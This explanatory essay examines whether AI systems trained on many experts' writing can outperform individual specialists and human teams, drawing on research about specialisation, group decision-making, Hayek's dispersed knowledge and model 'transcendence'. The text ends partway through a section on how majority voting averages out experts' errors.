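# The pooled knowledge of many experts as an advantage of AI systems

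## The argument and why human knowledge is divided

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous collection of text written by millions of people, including specialists in nearly every academic and practical field. A human expert spends years on one field and rarely masters more than two. Several writers have concluded that a language model therefore has an advantage over any individual expert, and perhaps over teams and institutions too. The advantage would lie in pooling, which means applying the knowledge of several people or models to one problem. Surgeons and radiologists at a hospital pool knowledge when they discuss a patient, whereas training a language model pools knowledge before anyone asks it a question.

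Stated that loosely the argument is hard to assess, since parts of it could be true while others fail. It rests on five premises:

1. Expertise takes years to acquire, so each person holds a small part of what humanity knows.
2. One AI system can hold much of what many experts know.
3. The system can recall the right piece, meaning that it produces a stored fact when a problem calls for it.
4. It can combine pieces, deriving something new from facts that came from different sources, more cheaply than people can by talking to one another.
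5. Enough valuable problems need such combining for the difference to matter.

The argument requires all five premises to hold. A model that stores a great deal but cannot find the relevant piece has no advantage over a specialist who can. If most valuable problems fall within a single field, breadth helps little, however well the model works. The premise about combining knowledge compares models with people, so evidence that committees waste what their members know supports it as much as evidence that models join facts well.

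### What a language model is

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one). The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete.

The weights, many billions of numbers, determine how the program turns input text into probabilities. They start out random. During training, the program processes web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. At each position it predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that follows. The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text), which would reach zero only if the model gave the right token a probability of one every time. A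 model predicts the end of "the boiling point of ethanol is" better if its weights encode the boiling point, so they come to encode it. Nobody enters the fact by hand, and engineers cannot look it up in the weights as they could in a database. Developers then train the model further on example conversations, on people's ratings of its answers, and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the context changes. The context is the text the model can read while answering, which includes the user's question, any attached documents and whatever the model has written so far. The model can copy a fact that is in the context, but recalling one from the weights is less reliable.

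Modern systems get around some of this. In written reasoning, or chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each step joins the context, so a fact the model has recalled once stays available for later steps. A search tool lets the model look up pages and add them to the context, so the system can use facts it didn't learn in training. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, alone or with other models. It might search the literature, run a calculation, and search again in light of the result. The "one system" in the argument can therefore include much more than a set of weights, and testing a model without tools may understate what the whole system can do.

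### Why each person knows so little

The best evidence on the division of human knowledge comes from economists who study inventors. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*, Jones (2008) starts from the fact that knowledge in a person's head cannot be transferred like property. Everyone is born knowing almost nothing and absorbs information at a limited rate. Newton said he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants, but Jones adds that anyone who wants to do the same "must first climb up their backs". As knowledge accumulates, there is more to learn before reaching that point. An inventor can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower field, which makes teammates necessary.

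Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor joined him in developing it, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

To test whether this pattern is general, Jones used 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors. Age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch technological field between consecutive patents, which Jones reads as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technology categories. The age figures are the weakest of these, because the inventors whose birth dates Jones could find were not a random sample, but they agree with older work by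 Jones. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011), the mean age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their noted innovations rose by six years over the 20th century.

One finding looks at first like trouble for the theory. Inventors in fields with a great deal of underlying knowledge do not start later than inventors in shallow ones. In 31 of the 36 categories the first patent comes at about age 29, whether the subject is organic compounds or furniture. Jones explains this with a model of career choice. Picture the knowledge behind an application, such as aircraft or drugs, as a circle of circumference 1. An inventor learns a share *b* of the circle, the field has depth *D*, and the cost of the education is

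E = (b × D)^ε, with ε > 0.

People choose fields as well as degrees, and they move between fields until all offer an equally good living. Everyone in a generation then accepts the same education cost E, so breadth times depth, b × D, is also equal across fields, and inventors in a field twice as deep are half as broad. A team has to cover the whole circle, which takes 1/b people, rounded up. If inventors in one field each cover two fifths of their circle, they need teams of three; in a field twice as deep, they each cover one fifth and need teams of five. Education lengthens over the generations in this model, but breadth still shrinks if the extra study can't keep up with the growing depth of knowledge.

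Teams have grown in academic research as well as in patenting. A 2007 study by Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi covered 19.9 million research articles, going back to 1955 for science and engineering. In those fields, the average number of authors per paper nearly doubled over 45 years, from 1.9 to 3.5. Teams wrote 17.5% of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. In mathematics, which needs no expensive laboratory, the share rose from 19% to 57%. The arts and humanities were the exception, with single authors still writing over 90% of papers. The three consider growing specialisation as one explanation, alongside costlier equipment, cheaper communication and changing customs about who counts as an author. None of the alternatives fits every field well. The growth of teams alone would be weak evidence that people know less of the whole, so the case depends on combining it with later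 starts and fewer changes of field.

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, find that researchers' work loses impact when they move away from their earlier subjects, across fields and career stages. The data cover 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, and the penalty has grown over time. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* estimates that a researcher who becomes more specialised by one standard deviation gains 25.7% in impact, though the reward shrinks with experience. Both studies measure impact by citations, so part of the penalty may reflect a newcomer's lack of reputation and contacts rather than a lack of knowledge.

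*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that scientists switch topics more often than they used to, which complicates the claim that expertise is narrowing. The most productive scientists switch less than average in the first dozen years of their careers and more than average later. This is compatible with narrowing expertise, because a topic can be far smaller than a field, but it does suggest that people can broaden once they have learned their first speciality.

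The premise about human limits therefore looks solid, but how much it matters for the rest of the argument is less clear. Innovation may instead have become harder because inventors have used up the easy ideas. Jones notes that the two mechanisms affect economic growth in much the same way, but they differ a lot in what a machine could do about them. A system that already holds the knowledge doesn't have to learn it first, but it cannot replace easy ideas that someone has already had. Jones names faster transfer of knowledge between generations as a possible escape from the burden, but adds that it "probably faces physiological limits", which are limits of human brains.

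### Where the argument comes from

Writers on machine intelligence discussed the advantages of digital minds long before language models, but they mostly wrote about advantages other than pooled expert knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to that idea in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), where he wrote that each new copy of a machine mind could start with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated. The copies would not need years of schooling, but the essay does not discuss how the first machine would acquire its knowledge.

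Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, drew up the fullest early list.

| Category | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster step-by-step thinking; more parallel processing and memory |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms; new mental modules for particular kinds of problem; adjustable motivation, without boredom or fatigue |
| Co-operation | Copying; perfect co-operation between copies; clearer and faster communication; transfer of skills |
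| Human handicaps that a digital mind might lack | Biases from limited computation; a habit of modelling every mind as human; beliefs that serve social ends over truth |

Sotala's list of advantages does not include learning from the writings of millions of people. Sotala considered two kinds of digital mind: an "upload", which is a human mind copied into software, and an artificial general intelligence, which might be little like a human mind. An upload would know what one person knew. The nearest entry on the list is the transfer of skills, in which one mind masters a skill and shares it with all the others as a self-contained module. Sotala said this would depend on whether skills can be separated into modules.

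*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a current list of AI advantages. It includes the capacity to memorise large parts of the internet, which today's systems already show. It also includes high-bandwidth sharing of experience between instances, an advantage that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has stressed for identical copies of a model. Under the report's standard, a superintelligent system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, so beating each expert separately would not be enough.

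Writers began to treat pooled knowledge as an advantage of AI in its own right once models with broad knowledge existed. In *the promise of polymath llms*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson counts the possible intersections between fields. Someone who knows N fields can look for N(N−1)/2 of them, so 10 fields give 45 pairs and 100 fields give 4,950. As an academic, Hanson has worked by applying the established tools of one field to the problems of another. He says universities neglect such work, partly because a conference on where two subjects meet will invite the most prestigious people from each and pass over specialists in the overlap. As a result, the beliefs of distant fields contradict one another and nobody notices. Hanson proposes that language models go through pairs of fields, look for the contradictions and resolve them, though he allows that the models may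 not yet reason well enough.

The formula counts all pairs, whether or not they are worth studying, and most of the 4,950 could yield nothing useful. Hanson's evidence to the contrary is largely his own career, which is suggestive, but he chose which intersections to work on.

Hoel (2025) makes a historical argument in *Polymaths are back from the dead*, dividing thinkers into those limited by their expertise and those limited by their creativity, and holding that expertise has slowly become the usual limit. The blogger JonLuca, writing in 2026 after an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the planar unit distance problem in geometry, describes AI as a possible new Renaissance man that applies top expertise from every relevant field at once. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) makes the economic argument that language models lower the unit cost of generalist thinking,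 much as steam power lowered the cost of mechanical work. It also warns that the complexity remains, since organisations then need specialists in matters such as data governance.

Not every AI system has broad knowledge. Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, observes that most large models for the natural sciences serve a single domain or type of data, and calls for one that spans them. AlphaFold, for example, transformed protein structure prediction but cannot help with a question about galaxies. The argument applies to general models, and to narrow ones only if they are combined.

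### One model, three kinds of superintelligence

Bostrom's later book, also titled *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass ours, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. Each suits different tasks, but any of them could eventually build the others, so in the long run all three could achieve the same things.

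A model trained on the writing of many people fits none of these neatly. It works fast, but a physicist sped up a thousandfold would still start with only a physicist's education and would have to spend some of the extra time studying law and medicine, which the model has already learned in training. Its knowledge comes from many people, but they do not interact inside it, so it cannot be improved the way a collective usually is, by organising its members better. As for quality, a model could know each field only as well as a good graduate student does, so that some people surpass it in every field, and still know more fields at that level than any one person.

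According to the guide, groups often do better because their members know different things, but it seems wrong to credit this to collectives as such, since a single fast system could also take varied approaches at different times. If so, variety of knowledge is an advantage distinct from the number of minds, and Bostrom's scheme has no separate category for it. Running thousands of copies of a model would create a collective in Bostrom's sense, but its members would all start with the same knowledge.

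### Breadth, depth and joining

Discussions of pooled knowledge often treat knowing more fields, knowing one field better, and combining fields as the same ability. The development of the microprocessor shows how they differ. Someone with breadth, meaning a working knowledge of both computer architecture and chip layout, could have told Hoff what kind of help he needed. Faggin had depth and could do the step that the others could not. Combining the fields meant turning the architecture and the means of making it into one working device. A model might have breadth across thousands of subjects but lack depth and the ability to combine them.

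*How to Measure the Intelligence of Large Language Models?* (2024) imagines a model trained on all text ever written and every thought that people ever voiced. In quantity, it would encompass all human knowledge. But the paper argues by analogy that a language model's abilities depend on those of the species that produced its data, just as a perfect model of songbirds' language would have trouble explaining relativity. If that is right, it limits the depth of a model's knowledge but not its advantage in breadth, because no single human knows close to everything that people know collectively. It also leaves open whether a model could produce new results by combining knowledge across fields, since a new result can follow from facts that people already had, in fields whose experts never shared them with each other.

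The analogy has become weaker even as an argument for a cap on depth, because developers no longer train only on human text. Genewein and colleagues list among recent work by AI systems a finite-time blow-up proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Such a proof could come from pooled knowledge, but it could also come from great skill within one field or from a search longer than any person would have the patience for. To credit pooling, one would have to know which facts the proof needed, which fields they came from, and whether specialists in any one of those fields already had them all.

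## What human teams and institutions gain and lose when they pool knowledge

People already make up for narrow expertise by working in groups. A hospital or an oil company employs specialists in dozens of fields, so a model that covers more fields than any one person may still have no advantage over such an organisation. Whether it does depends on how much of its members' knowledge a group manages to use, and on how much time and effort that takes.

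### What groups gain

The simplest way to pool knowledge is to average estimates. If several people guess the weight of an object, some guess too high and others too low, and the average tends to land closer to the truth than a typical guess. Suppose n people make errors that are zero on average and have the same variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between any two people's errors. The error of their average then has variance

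σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If nine people make independent errors (ρ = 0), the typical error of their average is a third of one person's. Averaging helps less when people tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they had the same teachers or read the same sources. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between their errors, the typical error of the average is 61% of one person's, and adding people without limit would only bring it down to 55%.

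Averaging also requires everybody to answer the same question, whereas experts from different fields usually answer different ones. When a team looks for oil, the geologist judges which rocks could hold it, the geophysicist uses seismic measurements to work out where those rocks lie, and the petroleum engineer designs a well that can bring the oil up at a profit. They have a good chance together but not much alone, and an average of their opinions would be meaningless. Adding experts helps only up to a point, because too many engineers on one project get in each other's way.

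Groups can also catch their members' mistakes. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an overview from a research project on the future of AI, collects experiments going back to the 1920s, most of which found that groups did better than individuals. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone. Nobody solved the last two problems, but the groups working on them mostly rejected wrong suggestions, and the person who spotted the error was usually not the one who had made the suggestion. Other results were less favorable to groups. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them, and a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust found that groups of four did no better than pairs on "twenty questions" problems.

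Puzzle experiments are weaker evidence for pooling than they seem. If one person solves a puzzle with probability 0.2, and everyone recognises the answer on seeing it, then four people working separately will include at least one solver with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The group far outperforms the average individual even though no member has learned anything from another. Comparing the group with its best member is a harder test, and groups sometimes fail it. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* discusses perception experiments in which pairs outperformed their better member when both were similarly good at the task, but did worse than that member when one was much better than the other.

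### Are institutions already superhuman minds?

AI Impacts treats human institutions as existing examples of superhuman intelligence. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one person who works there, and making even a pencil takes skills that one person would need a very long time to learn. If this is right, people have been building minds that know more than any one person for centuries, and a broadly trained model is a cheaper version of them.

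A commenter on the page objects that corporations are not superintelligent, because outsiders can often see what they are doing wrong. The objection rests on the idea of instrumental efficiency, which an agent has relative to you if you can never find a better way to reach its goals than the one it takes. A modern chess program comes close to this relative to an ordinary player, who should conclude that a strange-looking move by the program is a good one. Corporations fail this test. A company's share price commonly rises as soon as it dismisses a chief executive or reverses some other decision that many investors had recognised for years as a mistake. The investors could not make money by correcting the mistake, so it persisted.

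A reply in the same discussion accepts that corporations fall short of the best human institutions, but adds that efficiency is relative. A market draws on many more people than a corporation does, so a corporation can be inefficient compared with the market and still outwit any individual who tries to control it.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. The hospital example concerns breadth of knowledge, where institutions plainly exceed any one person. The example of the chief executive concerns judgement, and it is more informative about pooling because it shows how an institution can employ people who know the answer and still get it wrong. Investors, and probably employees, had the relevant knowledge, but the board either did not get it or did not act on it.

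The choice of institution to compare AI systems with also matters. Another commenter proposes a large scientific institute, a nation state, or the whole of human science over the last hundred years. Genewein and colleagues use a similar standard of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years. Controlled experiments cannot reach that scale and mostly study small groups, so evidence on large organisations has to come from economics and case histories.

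### The cost of coordination

Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits the division of labour. A village, for example, has too few patients to keep a heart surgeon busy. Becker and Murphy argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992) that in modern economies, the cost of combining specialists' work often limits the division of labour before market size does. This cost rises with the number of specialists.

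In their model, making a product requires a large number of tasks, and total output equals the output of whichever task yields least, so nobody can skip one. A team of n equally able workers divides the tasks evenly. A worker with fewer tasks has more time for each, and spends some of that time learning the task and the rest doing it. Extra time therefore pays off twice, through greater skill and through more hours of work, and output per member grows with the size of the team:

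B(H, n) = A × H^γ × n^θ.

Here H is the general knowledge available to everyone, and A, γ and θ are positive constants. A larger θ means that time spent learning a task raises productivity more. If nothing else mattered, everyone in the market would join a single team. But each member also bears a coordination cost C(n), which rises with n, so net output per member is

y = B(H, n) − C(n).

A team of n people is at its best size when a further member would add as much to the burden of coordination, C, as to the benefit, B, or ∂B/∂n = ∂C/∂n. In an invented example where B = 6√n and C = n for each member, a person working alone nets 5, each member of a team of nine nets 9, and each member of a team of 25 nets 5 again. If the burden of coordination halves, the best team size rises from nine to 36.

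In the model, growth in general knowledge raises the return to specialising, so teams get larger and each member covers less. This agrees with Jones's findings on inventors. Becker and Murphy give the example of medicine, where probably no more than 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, against over 75% in the United States by around 1990. People specialise less where coordination is difficult. Most paediatricians do not concentrate on one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Childhood cancer is an exception because diagnosing and treating it takes so much knowledge that having a specialist justifies the extra coordination.

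In another of their examples, an economist and a lawyer can work together on the economics of law, but one person with both degrees avoids the work of coordinating. Joint degrees are more common in law and economics than in health economics, which Becker and Murphy attribute to a medical degree costing far more than a law degree. For people, collaborating is usually cheaper than training in both fields. A model that learned law, economics and medicine well would change that comparison, because its users would not have to pay for the extra education.

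How much of C(n) such a model would save depends on what the cost consists of. Becker and Murphy include misunderstandings between specialists, but also shirking, which gets more tempting as each member's share of the output shrinks, and hold-ups, in which someone with an indispensable task demands a larger share. One model with the knowledge of nine specialists avoids the misunderstandings that can arise between nine people. But the company that uses it may still have departments with conflicting interests, which better knowledge won't necessarily reconcile.

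The number of possible conversations gives a rough idea of how fast the burden can grow. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nine experts have 9 × 8/2 = 36 possible channels, and a tenth expert adds nine more. Hanson uses the same formula to count intersections between fields, each of which is an opportunity for somebody who knows both. In a team of specialists, two people have to arrange a conversation to use that opportunity.

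Real teams rarely use all 36 channels. Nine experts who all report to one coordinator need only nine, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, count this reduction among the attractions of central control. But the coordinator becomes a bottleneck, because everything has to pass through one person, who may not understand what the experts say and can process only limited information. The paper cites estimates of the capacity of conscious, deliberate reasoning as low as 60 bits per second.

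### Knowing who knows what

Teams can also get by with fewer conversations when members know whom to ask. Psychologists call this transactive memory, an idea Daniel Wegner developed in the 1980s. Each member remembers some things and, for the rest, remembers who knows them. When new information comes in, the group passes it to whoever is responsible for that subject, and later questions go to the same person. A couple has a transactive memory if one partner keeps track of the bills and the other keeps track of the relatives' birthdays. On a team of nine experts, each member needs to know roughly what the other eight know about, which is much less to learn than their professions.

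Such a directory does seem to help. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments on group decisions and lists the few measures that improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. One of them is making it clearer which members know what. AI Impacts mentions a 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues in which groups with a history of working together detected deception better than newly formed groups. That fits the theory too, though the established groups may also have done better because their members trusted each other more.

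A directory of experts takes time to build, and it loses an entry whenever somebody leaves. It also helps only people who know what kind of expert they need. If an old result in metallurgy would solve a chemist's problem, but nothing about the problem looks metallurgical, the chemist has no reason to call a metallurgist. A single AI system with knowledge of both fields could help most in cases like this, if it makes the connection.

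### Facts that never come up

The teams in Becker and Murphy's model are efficient because they account for coordination costs when choosing their size. Experiments on group decisions have found a further loss, which group members often don't notice.

The experiments use hidden profiles, which are group tasks where members can identify the right choice only by sharing facts that each alone holds. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows one piece of exonerating evidence that the others don't. Each person therefore votes guilty, although together they have three exonerating pieces and only two incriminating ones. Voting cannot reveal this, even with votes weighted by confidence, because it combines people's conclusions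 without the evidence behind them.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the method. Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate, and other students had rated beforehand how desirable and important such facts were. In one condition, everyone read all the facts. In another, each member read only ten facts per candidate, but the group together had all 16.

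| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts | 8 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative |
| What each member read | 2 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 5 neutral, 1 negative | 1 positive, 8 neutral, 1 negative |

Candidate A is the best of the three when all the facts are considered, and B and C are equally good. But each member read only some of the facts, which made B look best and A look poor. In a further condition, Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that members would start out split between B and C, hoping that they would share more information if they argued.

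The groups could have reconstructed the full profiles by talking, but they chose the candidate who had the most support before the discussion. Before and after the discussion, the students listed what they remembered about the candidates, and the lists showed that talking had tended to preserve their distorted pictures. A choice of president has no answer that anyone could check, so "best" here means only the candidate whom the available facts favour most, a limit that Stasser and Titus acknowledge.

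Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member mentions any given fact they know with probability p, a fact that k members know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Stasser and Titus describe three people choosing between two options, with seven equally convincing facts for A and four for B. Everyone knows all four facts for B but only one of the facts for A, and each of the other six is known to only one person. If p is 0.3, a fact that all three know has a 66% chance of coming up, and a fact that one person knows has a 30% chance. On average, the discussion will contain 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, even though A has nearly twice as many in its favour. If p is 0.5, the averages are 3.5 for B and 3.9 for A. Stasser and Titus argue that people also tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer,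 which pushes the discussion back towards B.

In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports its finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all of them. Nicholson and colleagues report that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of the members' unique information the group mentioned, and at 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on that information. Squared, these correlations account for 31% and 6% of the variation between groups. Mentioning a fact at all thus seems to matter more than how long the group discusses it. Larger groups did not necessarily mention a greater proportion of what only one member knew, and they spent more of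 their time on what everyone knew.

Group members also have to let the shared facts change their minds. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2010 calculation by Faulmüller and others that almost half of all groups would fail even if members exchanged every fact, because people favour information that fits their first preference. Procedures can help. In one experiment, 40% of groups found the right answer when they exchanged facts before stating preferences, compared with 7% when they stated preferences first. Requiring a group to rank all the options also helped, as did genuine dissent from a minority. When researchers appointed members to argue for each candidate, groups brought up more unshared facts but made no better decisions.

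The teams with the most to gain from sharing information appear to share the least. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more performed better in every kind of task studied, but teams shared less when their members were more different from one another and had less knowledge in common, which describes a team of experts from distant fields.

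The most useful comparison for the AI argument is between a group whose members hold different facts and one person who has all the facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a test of people on three tasks of this kind. In the groups, 12.5% of answers were right before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people who had every fact from the start were right 60.4% of the time. Discussion therefore produced a little over half of the improvement that came with having every fact.

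These experiments probably overstate what real teams of experts lose. Researchers design hidden profiles so that first impressions mislead, and it is unclear how often real decisions have that structure. *Quality of group decisions by board members* points out that most of the research used undergraduates. Students assigned to groups at random have no established roles, whereas the geologist on an oil team knows that the others expect a report on the rocks. But the experiments also make sharing knowledge too easy, because their facts are short sentences that anyone can repeat, and much of what experts know does not come in that form.

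### Knowledge that stays with people

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody could collect all of the knowledge an economy runs on. He was responding to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. The board would need to know what Hayek called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which vehicle is about to travel half empty, or who has surplus stock that could cover an interruption in deliveries. Millions of people each know a few facts like these, and many of the facts would be out of date by the time they reached a planner, so Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

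Markets partly get around the problem because prices summarise what people know. When a mine closes, the price of its metal rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to learn why. This pools knowledge without anyone holding all of it. Becker and Murphy add that people acquire specialised knowledge because they expect to gain from it, an implication they say Hayek must have been aware of but did not stress. An economy that makes poor use of prices therefore uses specialised knowledge badly and also ends up with less of it.

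Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, drew attention to a different obstacle: tacit knowledge, the skill or know-how that people cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle or recognise a face. Surgeons hone their skill by operating, and even the best textbook a surgeon could write would leave some of it out. An article published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, extends the point to perseverance and skill with people, which develop slowly from early childhood and are hard to pass on through formal training. A model that learns only from text would seem to learn what is in the textbook and miss the rest.

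Companies also hold a great deal of written knowledge that they don't publish, including sales figures, maintenance logs and reports of failed experiments. A model could learn from these records without particular difficulty if it had access to them.

### How much of it AI can capture

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI undermines Hayek's argument, because it can turn much of this knowledge into data that a headquarters can store and copy. They describe three ways this happens. AI makes existing records easier to use, for instance by digitising archives. It learns tacit skills from recordings of people at work, such as transcripts and vehicle data. It also finds patterns that no person could have listed, as in detecting fraud or predicting protein structures. Their main example is the American retailer Walmart. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which stock was spare and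 which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a system that analyses Walmart's till records can give headquarters the advantage.

They set out the consequences in a model of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers. As long as only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the firm produces more if they also own the assets that go with it, such as the shop and its ovens, because they then have a stronger reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. This is Hayek's conclusion in the language of property rights. Once the knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership is certain to be better whenever

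λ > 1 + 3α.

In this condition λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that value which a manager could realise alone. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value by more than 60%. With N managers, and a headquarters that can process the information from only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

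With nine managers and α still at 0.2, λ must be above 3.75 if headquarters can keep up with three of them, but only above 1.25 if it can keep up with all nine. The second formula matters more for pooling because it separates having knowledge from being able to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K as well, because models can consider hundreds of pages or more at once and look up the rest.

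Retail history offers some support. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock. These cases show that decisions can move to the centre once local facts are recorded as data. But they are about the most favourable cases one could pick, because tills were recording sales as numbers long before language models existed.

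Even in retail, the data cover only part of what a good shopkeeper knows. A till records that a customer bought peppermint ice cream, but not that the customer settled for it after wanting something else, or is about to move away. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede several such limits. People are still better at reading faces and at many manual tasks, and they often learn more from a few examples. Models do worst on rare cases, for which there is little data, and in medicine these can be the cases where mistakes do most harm. Distance can also matter. A rover on Mars has to make its own decisions because a signal from Earth can take about 20 minutes to arrive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, which is plausible for rare cases, since data on them accumulate. It is less obvious for Hayek's facts about time and place, because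 new ones arise every day. A system has to keep collecting them, and training a model once on a large body of text does not help with that.

Their case is stronger on tacit knowledge. Polanyi's observation applies to what people can teach in words, but a model that learns from recordings of experts does not need anyone to state the rule. It needs enough recordings, and they have to capture the skill. Customer service over chat meets both conditions because the whole job takes place in text. Surgery meets them less well because surgeons rely heavily on touch, which video does not capture.

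Employees may not want their know-how recorded. IPWatchdog's *AI is Raising the Stakes on Intellectual Capital and IP Rights* (2026), a commentary for patent and copyright professionals, presents capturing it as a business opportunity, since it used to leave when employees moved to a competitor. But an expert whose judgement becomes company property has less bargaining power afterwards, and so less reason to develop that judgement or to display it where it can be recorded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentive to invest in their own skills. If it does, AI could capture more of today's expertise while people produce less of it in future.

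Captured knowledge does not have to end up at the centre, either. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters has its own tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the forecasting and stock control that used to require a large company, making headquarters less necessary. Goldfarb's conclusion depends on AI becoming cheap and widely available, as personal computers and the internet did.

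Goldfarb agrees with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI makes knowledge easier to move, which is the point that matters most for pooling. But a company can share knowledge freely inside the firm and still keep it from outsiders. Walmart's sales data give its systems an advantage over a shopkeeper, and Walmart has good reason to keep the data from competitors, so general models don't learn them. A general model can still use the data if Walmart puts them into its context or lets it search them. It would then apply its broad knowledge to Walmart's records, much as an outside consultant does, and would have to leave the records behind when it worked for someone else.

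## How training puts many people's knowledge into one model

A language model can surpass the people whose writing it imitates because it imitates many of them, and a group can do better than each of its members. A perfect copy of one lawyer would be only as good as that lawyer and would make the same mistakes.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave a name to the case in which a model trained to imitate a group of experts scores higher than every one of them. The definition starts with k experts. Expert i answers question x with answer y with probability f_i(y | x), and a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. R(f) stands for the average reward on a set of test questions. A model h that learned from the experts' combined text transcends them if

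R(h) > max R(f_i),

where the maximum runs over all k experts. The inequality compares the model with one person at a time, over the whole test. On an exam in law and cryptography, a model could therefore transcend a lawyer and a cryptographer while losing to each of them on their own subject.

Nothing in this kind of training aims at R directly. Predicting the next token pushes the model towards the mixture of what the experts write,

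f̄(y | x) = Σ g(i | x) × f_i(y | x),

where g(i | x) is the share of the text on question x that comes from expert i. If 30% of the text on a question gives a certain answer, an ideal imitator gives that answer 30% of the time.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model trained on many experts' work can score higher than any of them. The experts' errors can average out (skill denoising), the model can rely on whichever expert knows the topic (skill selection), or it can combine different experts' facts to answer a question that none of them could (skill generalisation).

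### Averaging out errors

Suppose five experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The vote is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for each voter. With 25 such experts, the vote would be right 85% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

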